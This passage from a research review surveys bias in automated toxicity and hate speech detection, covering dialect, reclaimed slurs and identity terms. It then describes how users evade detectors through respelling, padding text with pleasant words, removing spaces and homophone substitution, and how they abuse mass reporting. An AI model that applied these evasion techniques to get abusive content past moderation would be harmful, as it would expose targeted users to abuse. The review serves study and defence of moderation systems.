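More drastic methods carry greater risks. *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification* (2019) describes training a classifier on comments with subgroup bias removed, and warns in its abstract that removing the bias completely "can result in worse results". One method from Garg and colleagues, "blindness", replaces identity terms with a single placeholder. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" then get the same score, but the classifier can't recognise an insult that works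 only against one group.

All these methods need a list of identity terms, and they don't help groups missing from it. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) proposes a method for transformers that needs no list. During training, it penalises the network for concentrating its attention on a few words, which encourages the network to use more of the sentence.

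### Testing one skill at a time

False alarms on harmless mentions of a group are the easiest to fix. Slurs that members of a group use among themselves, and messages that quote abuse to condemn it, are harder to recognise as harmless because the same words are abusive in other settings. *HateCheck* tests these cases separately, dividing 3,728 short messages into 29 tests, of which 18 cover kinds of hate and 11 cover harmless messages that resemble it.

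The researchers chose the tests after reviewing earlier work and interviewing 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that filters flagged people who quoted abuse to criticise it. Each harmless message is a close variant of a hateful one, as with "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked every message, and the researchers kept only those that at least four labelled as intended.

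They tested two BERT classifiers, one fine-tuned on the tweets that Davidson and colleagues collected and the other on about 100,000 different tweets. They also tested Perspective's "identity attack" score, with a threshold of 0.5, and SiftNinja, a commercial filter. The table shows how often each labelled a harmless message as hateful.

| Harmless messages | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, other tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
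|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing without hate | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Neutral statements about a group | 79% | 41% | 16% | 0% |
| Positive statements about a group | 78% | 47% | 46% | 0% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 60% | 67% | 72% | 81% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 87% | 88% | 96% | 4% |
| Counterspeech that quotes hate | 73% | 67% | 84% | 20% |
| Counterspeech that refers to hate | 71% | 70% | 82% | 21% |

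SiftNinja's low error rates are misleading because it also missed 91% of the hateful messages. Perspective missed only 10.5%, but it had the highest error rates on negated hate and counterspeech. A site that used Perspective this way would often remove replies defending a group along with the attacks on it.

The detectors handled ordinary swearing almost perfectly, so strong language alone didn't usually cause false alarms. Perspective did far better than the BERT classifiers on neutral statements such as "I live with two Muslims". The Wikipedia text Jigsaw added may have helped with these, but encyclopedia articles contain few sentences like "You have to stop calling gay people disgusting". The researchers suggest adding training examples of negated hate, reclaimed slurs and counterspeech, but warn that new data can bring new biases.

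The results for reclaimed slurs depended heavily on the training labels. BERT trained on the Davidson tweets accepted every reclaimed use of "bitch" and 89.5% of the reclaimed uses of a racial slur, but flagged every reclaimed use of two homophobic slurs. The other BERT classifier flagged every reclaimed use of the same racial slur. Annotators of the Davidson tweets had tended to label sexist slurs as offensive rather than hateful. This explains both why the classifier trained on those tweets accepted "bitch" and why it was right about only 35% of the template messages about women, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups.

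The tests include only 81 messages with reclaimed slurs, and Perspective was tested in December 2020, so the exact percentages may not hold for other sites or later models. A detector that does well on the tests may still misread real conversations. The evidence on reclaimed slurs is also mostly about English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten other languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

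### Drag queens and white nationalists

*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) examined how Perspective scored the tweets of prominent American drag queens. It drew on research into "mock impoliteness", the friendly insults that some LGBTQ people exchange, partly to cope with hostility. Perspective rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The researchers read the tweets and found words that are usually offensive but had a different meaning in LGBTQ conversation.

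The comparison combines two kinds of error. Perspective gave friendly insults high scores and probably gave calmly worded prejudice low ones. An account's high average score doesn't show how many of its tweets a site would remove. Perspective's definition of toxicity includes rudeness, so a high score for a rude tweet can be correct by that definition but a mistake when a site uses the score to find hatred.

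The problem extends beyond famous performers. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) reports Dorn's finding that tweets by non-binary people were more likely to be misclassified as toxic. Toxicity scores were higher for gender groups with less representation. Hartmann and colleagues write that researchers outside Jigsaw could find such gaps in Perspective but not fully explain them, because Jigsaw disclosed too little about its data and annotators.

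### Twitch's AutoMod

Twitch lets streamers set AutoMod to block several kinds of message in their live chat. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* tested AutoMod's filters for discrimination and slurs between December 2024 and January 2025. The auditors opened channels that only they could see and used chatbots to post more than 107,000 comments from four collections. One bot posted the comments, another recorded which ones appeared, and a third recorded which ones AutoMod blocked. Twitch kept banning the bots, so the auditors needed 30 developer accounts.

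The table gives the results with the filters at their strictest setting.

| Collection | Contents | Hateful messages missed | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Real online posts | 81% | 9% |
| DynaHate | Artificial messages designed to fool classifiers | 59% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | Artificial implicit hate | 93% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Real implicit hate | 94% | 3% |
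| All four | | 78% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod blocked 41% of the hateful messages and 41% of the harmless ones, so it did no better than blocking at random. DynaHate is an unusually hard test, but AutoMod also missed most of the hate in the real posts, even though the auditors counted a post as hateful only if all its annotators had called it offensive.

Many of the missed messages contained no swearing or slurs. The auditors took 110 such messages from the Social Bias Inference Corpus and replaced the name of the group with a slur for it. AutoMod then blocked all 110. The original messages were also prejudiced, so the slur alone must have triggered the filter.

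Other messages disappeared before reaching AutoMod, with no record of being published or blocked. Most contained particular slurs, and the auditors suspect that Twitch removes them with a separate blocklist. This happened to 55% of the hateful messages about sex, sexuality and gender but only 1.5% of the misogynistic ones, so protection may depend partly on which slurs are on the list.

The auditors also tested Twitch's promise to allow sensitive words used "in an empowering way" when the intent is clear. They chose 20 sensitive phrases that weren't slurs and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write harmless sentences containing them, including educational and empowering ones. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. A typical streamer would see much lower rates, because every test sentence contained a phrase chosen for its sensitivity,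 but these are the sentences Twitch promised to allow. A streamer can set AutoMod to allow a phrase, though hostile viewers can then use it too.

AutoMod also ignored the surrounding conversation. It blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether the auditors posted them alone or mixed them with 100 harmless ones.

### Do language models make fewer of these mistakes?

The auditors also asked several language models to classify messages using Twitch's community guidelines. The models did better than AutoMod without training on Twitch's decisions. This is good evidence that AutoMod lags behind what current technology can do, although Twitch has to screen live chat very quickly. The comparison measured hate speech detection in general, so it doesn't show how well the models handled reclaimed slurs or counterspeech.

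Newer commercial services can still make the old errors. A 2025 study by Hartmann and others examined moderation services, including OpenAI's. Most of them flagged too many reclaimed slurs, educational messages and examples of counterspeech, and missed too much implicit hate. They also often relied on words such as "black".

A language model can follow a written exception for counterspeech, and a message that condemns what it quotes usually contains enough information to apply that exception. Reclaimed slurs are harder because the same sentence can be affectionate from one person and hostile from another, and a model that receives only the text of a chat message often cannot tell who is speaking.

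## Unequal error rates across dialects and languages

A filter that has no information about the speaker also misclassifies text because of the variety of English it is written in. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report that Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 0.06 for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 0.95. The two sentences mean the same thing in African American English (AAE), a variety that many Black Americans speak.

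### How a dialect comes to look abusive

Annotators who don't speak African American English (AAE) may mistake its ordinary expressions for insults, especially since they usually see a tweet without any information about its author. For example, the reclaimed racial slur ending in "-a" often means little more than "guy" in AAE but is offensive elsewhere.

Collecting tweets by keyword makes the problem worse. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) describes this effect in the 2017 dataset that separated hate speech from offensive language. That dataset was built by searching for terms from the Hatebase list, and some terms common in AAE appeared on Twitter far more often than the others. It therefore contains a lot of AAE, but few of the everyday AAE tweets that would teach a classifier that the dialect is harmless. *Demoting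 Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) adds that a classifier can learn to associate AAE with abuse even if every label is correct.

*Annotators with Attitudes* found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English (AAE) as toxic, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research.

### The gap in false positives

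Twitter profiles don't usually state a user's race, so Sap and colleagues estimated the dialect of each tweet from its words. They used a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor had trained on about 60 million tweets with known locations and census data for those places. The model had learned which words were typical of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian areas, and it estimates the probability that a tweet is in African American English (AAE).

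The researchers compared these probabilities with the human labels in two collections, the 24,783 tweets from 2017 and about 100,000 that Founta and colleagues published in 2018. AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and 0.36 with "abusive" in the second. It had almost no correlation with the first collection's "hate speech" label (−0.06), so those annotators mostly treated the dialect as offensive rather than hateful.

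The researchers then trained a recurrent neural network on each collection and counted its errors on tweets held back for testing. "White-aligned" means the wording is typical of white areas.

| Training collection | Measure | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Not offensive, but classified as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 2017 | Offensive or hateful, but classified as neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |
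| 2017 | Overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| 2018 | Not abusive, but classified as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 2018 | Abusive, hateful or spam, but classified as none of these | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The network trained on the 2017 collection wrongly flagged 46.3% of the African American English (AAE) tweets that annotators had labelled inoffensive, yet it was more accurate on AAE than on white-aligned English. Both results are possible only if annotators had labelled at least 87% of the AAE test tweets offensive, in which case a classifier that flags almost all of them will usually agree with the annotators. The 46.3% is uncertain because it comes from a small part of the test set.

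### Telling annotators the dialect

Sap and colleagues had crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets to test whether the labels depended on what annotators knew. One group saw only the text, another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English (AAE).

| Information shown | Offensive to you? | Could it offend anyone? |
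|---|---|---|
| Text only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Text and dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Text and likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

Knowing the dialect significantly reduced the workers' ratings of whether a tweet could offend anyone, but not their ratings of whether it offended them personally. Knowing the likely race reduced both.

Besides identifying the dialect, the instructions told workers that certain words, including the slur ending in "-a", are harmless in AAE. Some workers may simply have followed this advice, and others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as the researchers acknowledge. The experiment shows that a platform can change its labels by giving annotators guidance about a dialect. It doesn't show which labels were right, because about three-quarters of the workers were white and the researchers had no judgments from AAE speakers for comparison. *Handling Bias in Toxic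 Speech Detection* (2022) also warns that such information can sometimes encourage annotators' prejudices.

### The same pattern in five collections

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a logistic regression classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets. They then ran all five classifiers on tweets by people whose language was mostly Black-aligned or white-aligned, according to the Blodgett model.

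| Training collection | Label | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem, 2016 | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson and others, 2017 | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Davidson and others, 2017 | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Golbeck and others, 2017 | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
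| Founta and others, 2018 | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Founta and others, 2018 | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |

The classifier trained on Waseem's own collection, which feminist and anti-racism activists had labelled, still flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones. Only the "racism" label in the Waseem and Hovy collection was clearly applied more often to white-aligned tweets. The classifier gave it to 0.3% of them and 0.1% of Black-aligned tweets.

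These are flagging rates, not error rates, because nobody had labelled the test tweets for abuse. If one group's tweets contained more abuse, an accurate classifier would flag more of them, so the researchers also compared tweets that contained the same word. Most of the gaps shrank, so differences in how often the groups use certain words explain part of the original result. For example, the slur ending in "-a" appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones.

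Some gaps remained or grew. Among tweets containing "bitch", the classifier trained on the Founta collection labelled 7.4% of Black-aligned tweets as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of white-aligned tweets.

### Do words or grammar cause the gap?

Both studies inferred dialect with the Blodgett model, which relies on words, as toxicity classifiers do. If the model and the classifiers rely on the same words, some correlation is inevitable. Sap and colleagues partly addressed this problem with tweets by 4,132 people who had reported their own race. The classifier trained on the 2017 collection gave the label "offensive" an average probability of 20.0% for Black authors and 13.5% for white authors, a ratio of 1.5. The ratio was 2.1 when the researchers used inferred dialect.

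The smaller gap is expected because many Black users write in AAE only in some tweets or not at all. The gap still doesn't prove that the extra flags were mistakes. The researchers assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and said that testing this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms.

Perspective's toxicity scores correlated with African American English at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled collections, but at only 0.04 with whether writers reported being Black. Researchers used keywords to gather both collections, which may explain much of the stronger association.

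Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice*, asked which features of AAE lead classifiers to flag it. They fine-tuned BERT on each of the same two collections and ran both classifiers on 50,000 tweets that were very likely to be in AAE. In about 6,000 tweets with swear words, they replaced the swear words with milder words of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass".

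| Classifier's label | Original tweets | After replacing swear words |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive (2017 collection) | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Abusive (2018 collection) | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hate speech (2018 collection) | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Grammar seemed to matter much less. The researchers looked for four kinds of AAE grammar, including "finna" for something about to happen, "be" for a habit, as in "he be working out", and double negatives. The classifier trained on the 2017 collection labeled 28.5% of all 50,000 tweets offensive, compared with between 25% and 29% of the tweets with each kind of grammar.

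The experiment can't explain the whole gap between dialects, because it included only AAE. Nearly two-thirds of the edited tweets remained "offensive". Some may still have contained swear words, because in a sample of 50 edited tweets, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the work in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice* and broadly confirmed the effect of swear words, but the size of the effect depended heavily on which replacements they chose.

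### Correcting the classifier or the labels

If the labels are biased, a designer can either train the classifier to resist the bias or correct the labels. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared both approaches on the 2018 collection, using the transformer RoBERTa.

One automatic method trained the transformer alongside a simple classifier that used only the estimated dialect, which encouraged the transformer to rely on other features. The researchers discarded the simple classifier after training. Another method kept only the third of the training tweets that were hardest for a model to classify, on the theory that easy examples contain the most misleading shortcuts.

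To correct the labels, the researchers had GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. They relabeled a tweet "non-toxic" if annotators had called it toxic but a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic AAE labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

The last two columns show how many tweets each classifier flagged in a separate set by authors who had reported their race.

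| Training method | False positive rate on AAE | Flagged, Black authors | Flagged, white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Trained alongside a dialect-only classifier | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Correcting the labels worked best, but it closed only about a third of the gap between Black and white authors. Training on the hardest tweets helped on AAE but left that gap almost unchanged. Zhou and colleagues present their relabelling as a demonstration and warn against using it in practice, partly because GPT-3 was probably trained on little AAE. They recommend recruiting AAE speakers to label tweets instead.

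Other automatic methods may do better. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) combined a general classifier with one specialised in African American English (AAE), and report that this substantially reduced racial bias with little loss of performance. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* used adversarial training, which penalises a network if another model can detect AAE from the network's internal representation of a tweet. Zhou and colleagues describe the improvement in fairness from this method as small.

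### Why the error rates can't all be equal

Even with perfect labels, designers have to decide which error rates should be equal. Suppose groups A and B each post 10,000 comments, and 10% of group A's comments are toxic, compared with 2% of group B's. The table shows three ways to make a filter treat the two groups alike.

| What is equal | Group | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
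| Recall and false positive rate | A | 80% | 2% | 82% |
| | B | 80% | 2% | 45% |
| Recall and precision | A | 80% | 2% | 82% |
| | B | 80% | 0.4% | 82% |
| False positive rate and precision | A | 15% | 0.4% | 82% |
| | B | 80% | 0.4% | 82% |

In the first case, the filter correctly flags 800 comments from group A and 160 from group B, but it wrongly flags similar numbers from each (180 and 196). More than half of the flags in group B are therefore mistakes. In the second case, a flag is equally likely to be correct for either group, but an acceptable comment from group A is over five times as likely to be flagged as one from group B. In the third case, the filter removes that difference by missing 85% of the toxic comments in group A.

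The conflict follows from the formula for precision in the first section. With $R$ for recall, $r$ for the base rate and $p$ for precision, it becomes

$$\text{FPR} = R \times \frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

If two groups have different base rates but a filter has the same precision and recall for both, its false positive rates for the two groups must differ unless it never flags an acceptable comment.

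Biased labels can also make a filter look fairer than it is. In the first case, suppose annotators misunderstood half of group A's 1,000 "toxic" comments, which were actually acceptable. The filter flags 80% of these 500 comments, so 400 flags that were counted as correct are false positives. The filter's actual false positive rate for group A is 6.1% instead of 2%, and its precision is 41% instead of 82%.

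The false positive rate is the most direct measure of harm to people who write in a dialect, but calculating it properly requires labels from people who understand the dialect.

### Insults and identities outside the United States

Many tweets from India mix English with words from Indian languages. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh et al., 2021) found that Perspective missed some insults in these tweets and reacted to harmless names instead.

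| Text | Perspective score |
|---|---|
| "Madarchod, let it go!" (Hindi for "motherfucker") | 0.10 |
| "Motherfucker, let it go!" | 0.97 |
| "You are a Tamilian!" | 0.74 |
| "You are a Californian!" | 0.17 |

To look for such errors without a ready-made list of words, the researchers took 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines. For each country, they found words that were unusually common in the tweets Perspective scored as toxic. They then substituted these words for "person" in 33 template sentences, such as "I am going to the movies with a person", and grouped words that changed the scores in similar ways.

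About 25 people in each country rated how offensive the words were. In India, raters found a group of words including "muslim" and "feminist", which raised Perspective's scores considerably, no more offensive than a group that hardly affected the scores. They did object to words such as "presstitute", an insult for journalists, which raised the scores only slightly. The results were less clear in Nigeria, where raters found the equivalent of the first group more offensive than the researchers had expected.

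### The German scores

A language can also receive high scores for unknown reasons. In *Toxic Bias* (2023), Nogara, Pierri and colleagues ran Perspective on about 2.7 million random tweets from 11 European countries. The median score was 0.075 in German-speaking countries and 0.023 elsewhere.

To test whether Germans write more toxic tweets, the researchers machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English. The German originals typically scored 0.085 higher than the translations. At a threshold of 0.7, a site would have removed ten times as many tweets in German as in English. Machine translation can soften insults, but that can't be the main cause of the gap, because Italian tweets scored about the same after translation into English and higher after translation into German. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones.

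The researchers found no words or letters, such as "ü", that explained the difference. A few exact scores accounted for more than 10% of the German results, which suggests a fault in the model. The error could have affected earlier research, such as a study they cite that found German messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory more toxic than English ones. Outsiders can't inspect the model, so the cause may never be known once Perspective closes.

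*HateDay* tested publicly available detectors on random tweets from a single day, 21 September 2022, in eight languages and from four English-speaking countries. The detectors performed far worse on these tweets than on academic test sets, especially in non-European languages.

### Have language models narrowed the gap?

Large language models learn from much more text than earlier classifiers, but they still associate AAE with negative traits. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models from several parts of the world by measuring which adjectives they linked to speakers of different dialects. Nine showed elevated negative associations with AAE speakers as neighbours, and all ten did with them as roommates.

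Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, tested language models on pairs of tweets that expressed the same intent in African American English and standard American English. Even after safety training, the models linked the two versions with different racial stereotypes, and the bias grew when the researchers named the dialects.

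A model that associates a dialect with bad traits won't necessarily flag more harmless posts in that dialect, so these tests are only indirect evidence about moderation. In a more direct test, researchers had language models label tweets and then trained classifiers on the labels. The classifiers had a higher false positive rate on AAE, much like those trained on human labels. Giving the language models information about dialect made them more likely to assign AAE tweets to categories such as "hate" and "abusive", the opposite of its effect on the crowd workers in 2019.

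There is less evidence on languages with little labelled data, but the Bangla model described earlier shows that a model can score well on a standard test and still have serious weaknesses. In the review of 56 studies that Vergani summarises, studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to report fairness tests, but only 36% of all the studies reported them fully.

None of these results shows that the gap has narrowed, and none measures a current model's false positive rate on AAE posts that AAE speakers have judged. In 2022, Harris and colleagues called for a collection of reliably labeled hate speech data from Black users of AAE, which would make such a test possible.

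## How users evade and exploit the detectors

Detectors make some mistakes because people know or suspect that software will check what they write. They respell words, surround an insult with pleasant phrases or agree on a code word, and operators adjust their filters in response. Spertus predicted such an arms race in 1997. Some people use the same methods without meaning to abuse anyone. Dissidents use them to avoid censorship, and many ordinary users disguise words that may not be banned on any platform.

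### A disguise for each kind of detector

A disguise usually works against one way of processing text and may do nothing against another.

| Disguise | Example | What it defeats | Why it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed spelling or spacing | "1d10t", "i d i o t" | Keyword lists and classifiers based on words | The program finds no word it knows |
| Added harmless words | An insult followed by a string of pleasant words | Classifiers that add up word weights | The pleasant words count against the insult |
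| Code words | "River crab", which sounds like Chinese slang for censorship | Lists, and models trained on older text | The new meaning was rare or absent in that text |
| Irony and allusion | "What a genius" | Models that have seen few similar examples | The words match sincere praise |

In the earlier naive Bayes example, a comment containing "idiot" had odds of 30 to 9 of being toxic, or 77%. Suppose the writer adds "thanks" and "weekend", each half as common in toxic comments as in acceptable ones. Each word halves the odds, which fall to 7.5 to 9, or 45%. The comment is just as insulting, but a filter with a 50% threshold would now let it through. A keyword list would still catch it, because it only checks whether "idiot" is there.

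### Misspelled insults and Perspective in 2017

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, tested the service in the month it opened. They took nine sample phrases from its demonstration website and altered the insulting words by hand, trying different changes until the score fell sharply. They also negated each original phrase to make it harmless. Four of the nine show the pattern:

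| Original phrase | Original score | Disguised | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's stupid and wrong" | 89% | 17% ("stuipd") | 83% |
| "They are stupid and ignorant with no class" | 91% | 11% ("st.upid", "ig.norant") | 84% |
| "If they voted for Hilary they are idiots" | 90% | 12% ("id.iots") | 81% |
| "Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron" | 80% | 13% ("mo.ron") | 65% |

Across all nine phrases, Perspective scored the disguised insults between 2% and 20% and the harmless negations between 65% and 84%. Any threshold low enough to catch the disguised insults would also have flagged every negated phrase and most random gibberish words, which scored 34%.

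Nine phrases are a small sample, and Perspective handled random misspellings better than deliberately chosen ones. But a change that disguised a word in one phrase usually worked in others, so an abuser could have reused it. Jigsaw later updated the service, and other researchers who retested the same disguised phrases in 2018 got scores between 38% and 94%.

### Which classifiers held up best

In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) used a program to disguise the hateful messages in whole test collections, leaving the other messages unchanged. They tested seven classifiers: two that used sequences of characters and were trained on Wikipedia comments, and five that used words and were trained on tweets. The program swapped letters inside words, replaced letters with digits, inserted spaces, removed all spaces, or added 10 to 50 harmless words. These words came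 either from a list of common English words or from the classifier's own non-hateful training messages.

The researchers then retrained each classifier on a mixture of normal and altered messages. The table gives F1 scores for hateful messages before and after retraining, for one classifier of each type.

| Change to the message | Characters, before | Characters, after | Words, before | Words, after |
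|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.70 | – |
| Letters swapped | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Digits for letters | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Spaces inserted | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Common words added | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Removing the spaces turns a message into one long unknown word, and none of the five word-based classifiers scored above 0.01 on such messages. Character-based classifiers can still find most of the letter sequences they learned. But part of their advantage may come from the data, since the Wikipedia comments averaged 84 words and the tweets 20.

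Adding words made nearly every classifier perform worse. The main exception was a logistic regression model trained on the tweets that Davidson and colleagues collected. Most of its non-hateful training tweets were offensive, so ordinary words were only weak evidence that a tweet was harmless.

The study takes its title from a combined attack, in which the program removed all spaces and added the word "love". The word-based classifiers again scored close to zero, and the character-based ones fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. Perspective's scores for the nine phrases from 2017 dropped from at least 0.88 to at most 0.37.

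Gröndahl and colleagues argue that the weakness lies in classification itself, because a classifier weighs the text as a whole, while one hateful sentence makes a message hateful however much pleasant text surrounds it. Spammers had already exploited this weakness in email filters with "good word attacks". The researchers suggest reconsidering keyword lists, which ignore the surrounding words, though a list helps only if the writer spells the insult normally. A site could also score each sentence separately and act on the highest score, but it would then remove more counterspeech, because it would judge a quoted insult without the sentence that condemns it.

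### How bans produce new spellings

Instagram banned some of the tags that members of communities promoting eating disorders used to find each other. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) describes Chancellor and colleagues' finding that members then adopted respelled tags, such as "thyghgapp" for "thigh gap". Posts with the respelled tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community. The people most attached to the community may have been the first to adopt new spellings, so this doesn't prove that the ban made anyone worse.

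In a follow-up, *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017), Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues examined more than two million Instagram posts and found that unusual spellings became more frequent over time. They point out that distinctive spelling also helps a community tell members from outsiders, so a respelling may survive even when nobody needs it to avoid a filter. Chancellor proposed leaving the tags searchable and showing links to organisations that offer help, or suggesting recovery-related terms in the search box.

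Chinese writers have especially many ways to disguise a word, because many characters share a sound. The word for "harmonise", a slang term for censorship, sounds almost the same as "river crab", so people protested against censorship by posting about crabs. In *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015) measured how much longer such substitutions kept posts up on Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network. They reposted 608 censored posts twice each from new accounts, once in the original wording and once with the sensitive words replaced by similar-sounding characters.

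After two days, about 41% of the published posts in each group had disappeared. Among posts that the site removed individually, the disguised ones lasted 3.94 hours on average and the originals 1.3 hours, although the average for the originals comes from only 31 posts. Three native speakers read each of the 608 disguised posts, and at least two of them understood all but three of the posts, even though readers correctly guessed every original word only 30% of the time.

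The researchers also estimated what would happen if the censors tried to catch the substitutes. The substitutes for one keyword matched about 47,000 innocent posts a day, which would take a person reading 50 posts a minute more than 15 hours to check. If the site automatically blocked the substitutes for all 422 keywords in the study, it would lose roughly 20 million posts a day, or a fifth of its traffic.

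### When ordinary speakers disguise their words

On TikTok and similar platforms, people write "unalived" for "killed" and "seggs" for "sex". This practice, called algospeak, is most common among people who think a platform's software will hide or remove their posts. BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) reports that many people believe in a secret list of forbidden words and change their behaviour whether or not it exists. Some TikTok creators began disguising words after the platform removed videos about sex education, race or LGBTQ life that broke no rule that they could find.

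News organisations also alter words to avoid being flagged. Erika Marzano of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok sometimes flags the broadcaster's videos about drug policy or extremism almost immediately. Her team replaces letters with symbols, numbers and asterisks. It avoids code words such as "corn", which some TikTok users write for "porn", because people outside the group or language may not understand them. Zhao's *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* studies the captions of more than 200,000 film summaries from 96 YouTube channels, most of which are also prominent on the Chinese version of TikTok.

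The disguises make legitimate speech harder to find and understand. Someone searching for "suicide" may miss a prevention video that says "unalive". The disguises also burden some users more than others. In an interview with the University of Illinois, the researcher Kendra Calhoun said that people of all backgrounds censor their own language on TikTok, but that those most afraid of suppression came mainly from marginalised groups. TikTok publishes no statistics that would show how justified their fears are.

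A platform can add code words to its filters, but these words become less reliable signs of a writer's intent as more ordinary people use them. "Unalive" can appear in a threat or in a message urging someone to seek help. A filter that treated "corn" as a sexual term would mostly flag posts about farming and cooking.

### False reports

Users can also exploit moderation by mass-reporting people who have broken no rules. In December 2021, Meta announced that it had removed a network of accounts in Vietnam that filed hundreds or thousands of complaints against activists and other critics of the government.

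Coordinated reporting works if a platform treats each report as separate evidence. Suppose 1% of posts break the rules, and a viewer is five times as likely to report a rule-breaking post as an acceptable one. Each independent report then multiplies the odds that a post breaks the rules by five, so one report raises the probability from 1% to about 5%, and three raise it to 56%, enough for removal at a threshold of 50%. But if three members of a group report everything their targets post, their reports contain no information about whether a given post breaks the rules, and the probability is still 1%. A platform that treats those reports as independent double-counts evidence, the same error that makes naive Bayes classifiers overconfident.

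A platform can give less weight to reports from accounts that act together or have often reported acceptable posts. This protects people targeted by false reports, but it can harm victims of abuse who ask their friends to report it.

False reports can do lasting damage if they become training data. Yahoo's labels, for example, came partly from users' complaints. Perspective's demonstration site let visitors correct its scores, and Hosseini and colleagues warned that attackers could use this feature to teach the classifier that certain insults were harmless. They didn't try this, so it isn't known whether it would have worked.

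### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to undo the disguise before classifying the text. A program can delete stray dots, read digits as letters or correct the spelling. When Gröndahl and colleagues added a spell-checker, the score of the word-based network in the table rose from 0.40 to 0.67 on messages with swapped letters, close to its original 0.70. Another network's score rose only from 0.23 to 0.43. Hosseini and colleagues warn that spell-checking may increase false alarms. A spell-checker whose dictionary lacks the surname "Moran" could change it to "moron". Matching by edit distance carries the same risk.

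Character-based classifiers need less correction. Gröndahl and colleagues made theirs immune to changes in spacing by deleting every space from the training and test messages, which lowered F1 by no more than 0.03. But deleting spaces hides where words begin, which makes the Scunthorpe problem worse. Jigsaw's later model for Perspective, which reads bytes, likewise needs no list of known words.

Hosseini and colleagues also suggest temporarily blocking people whose comments repeatedly fail the filter, since evaders often need several attempts. But some sites invite commenters to rewrite flagged comments, and there the block would punish people who were trying to comply, including those whose first version was wrongly flagged.

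#### Training on attacks

Another approach is to collect disguised messages and train on them. Nobody can collect every variant, since doubling one letter of "idiot", swapping two neighbouring letters or inserting one dot gives 13 new spellings. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) instead paid 20 trained annotators to look for a particular classifier's mistakes.

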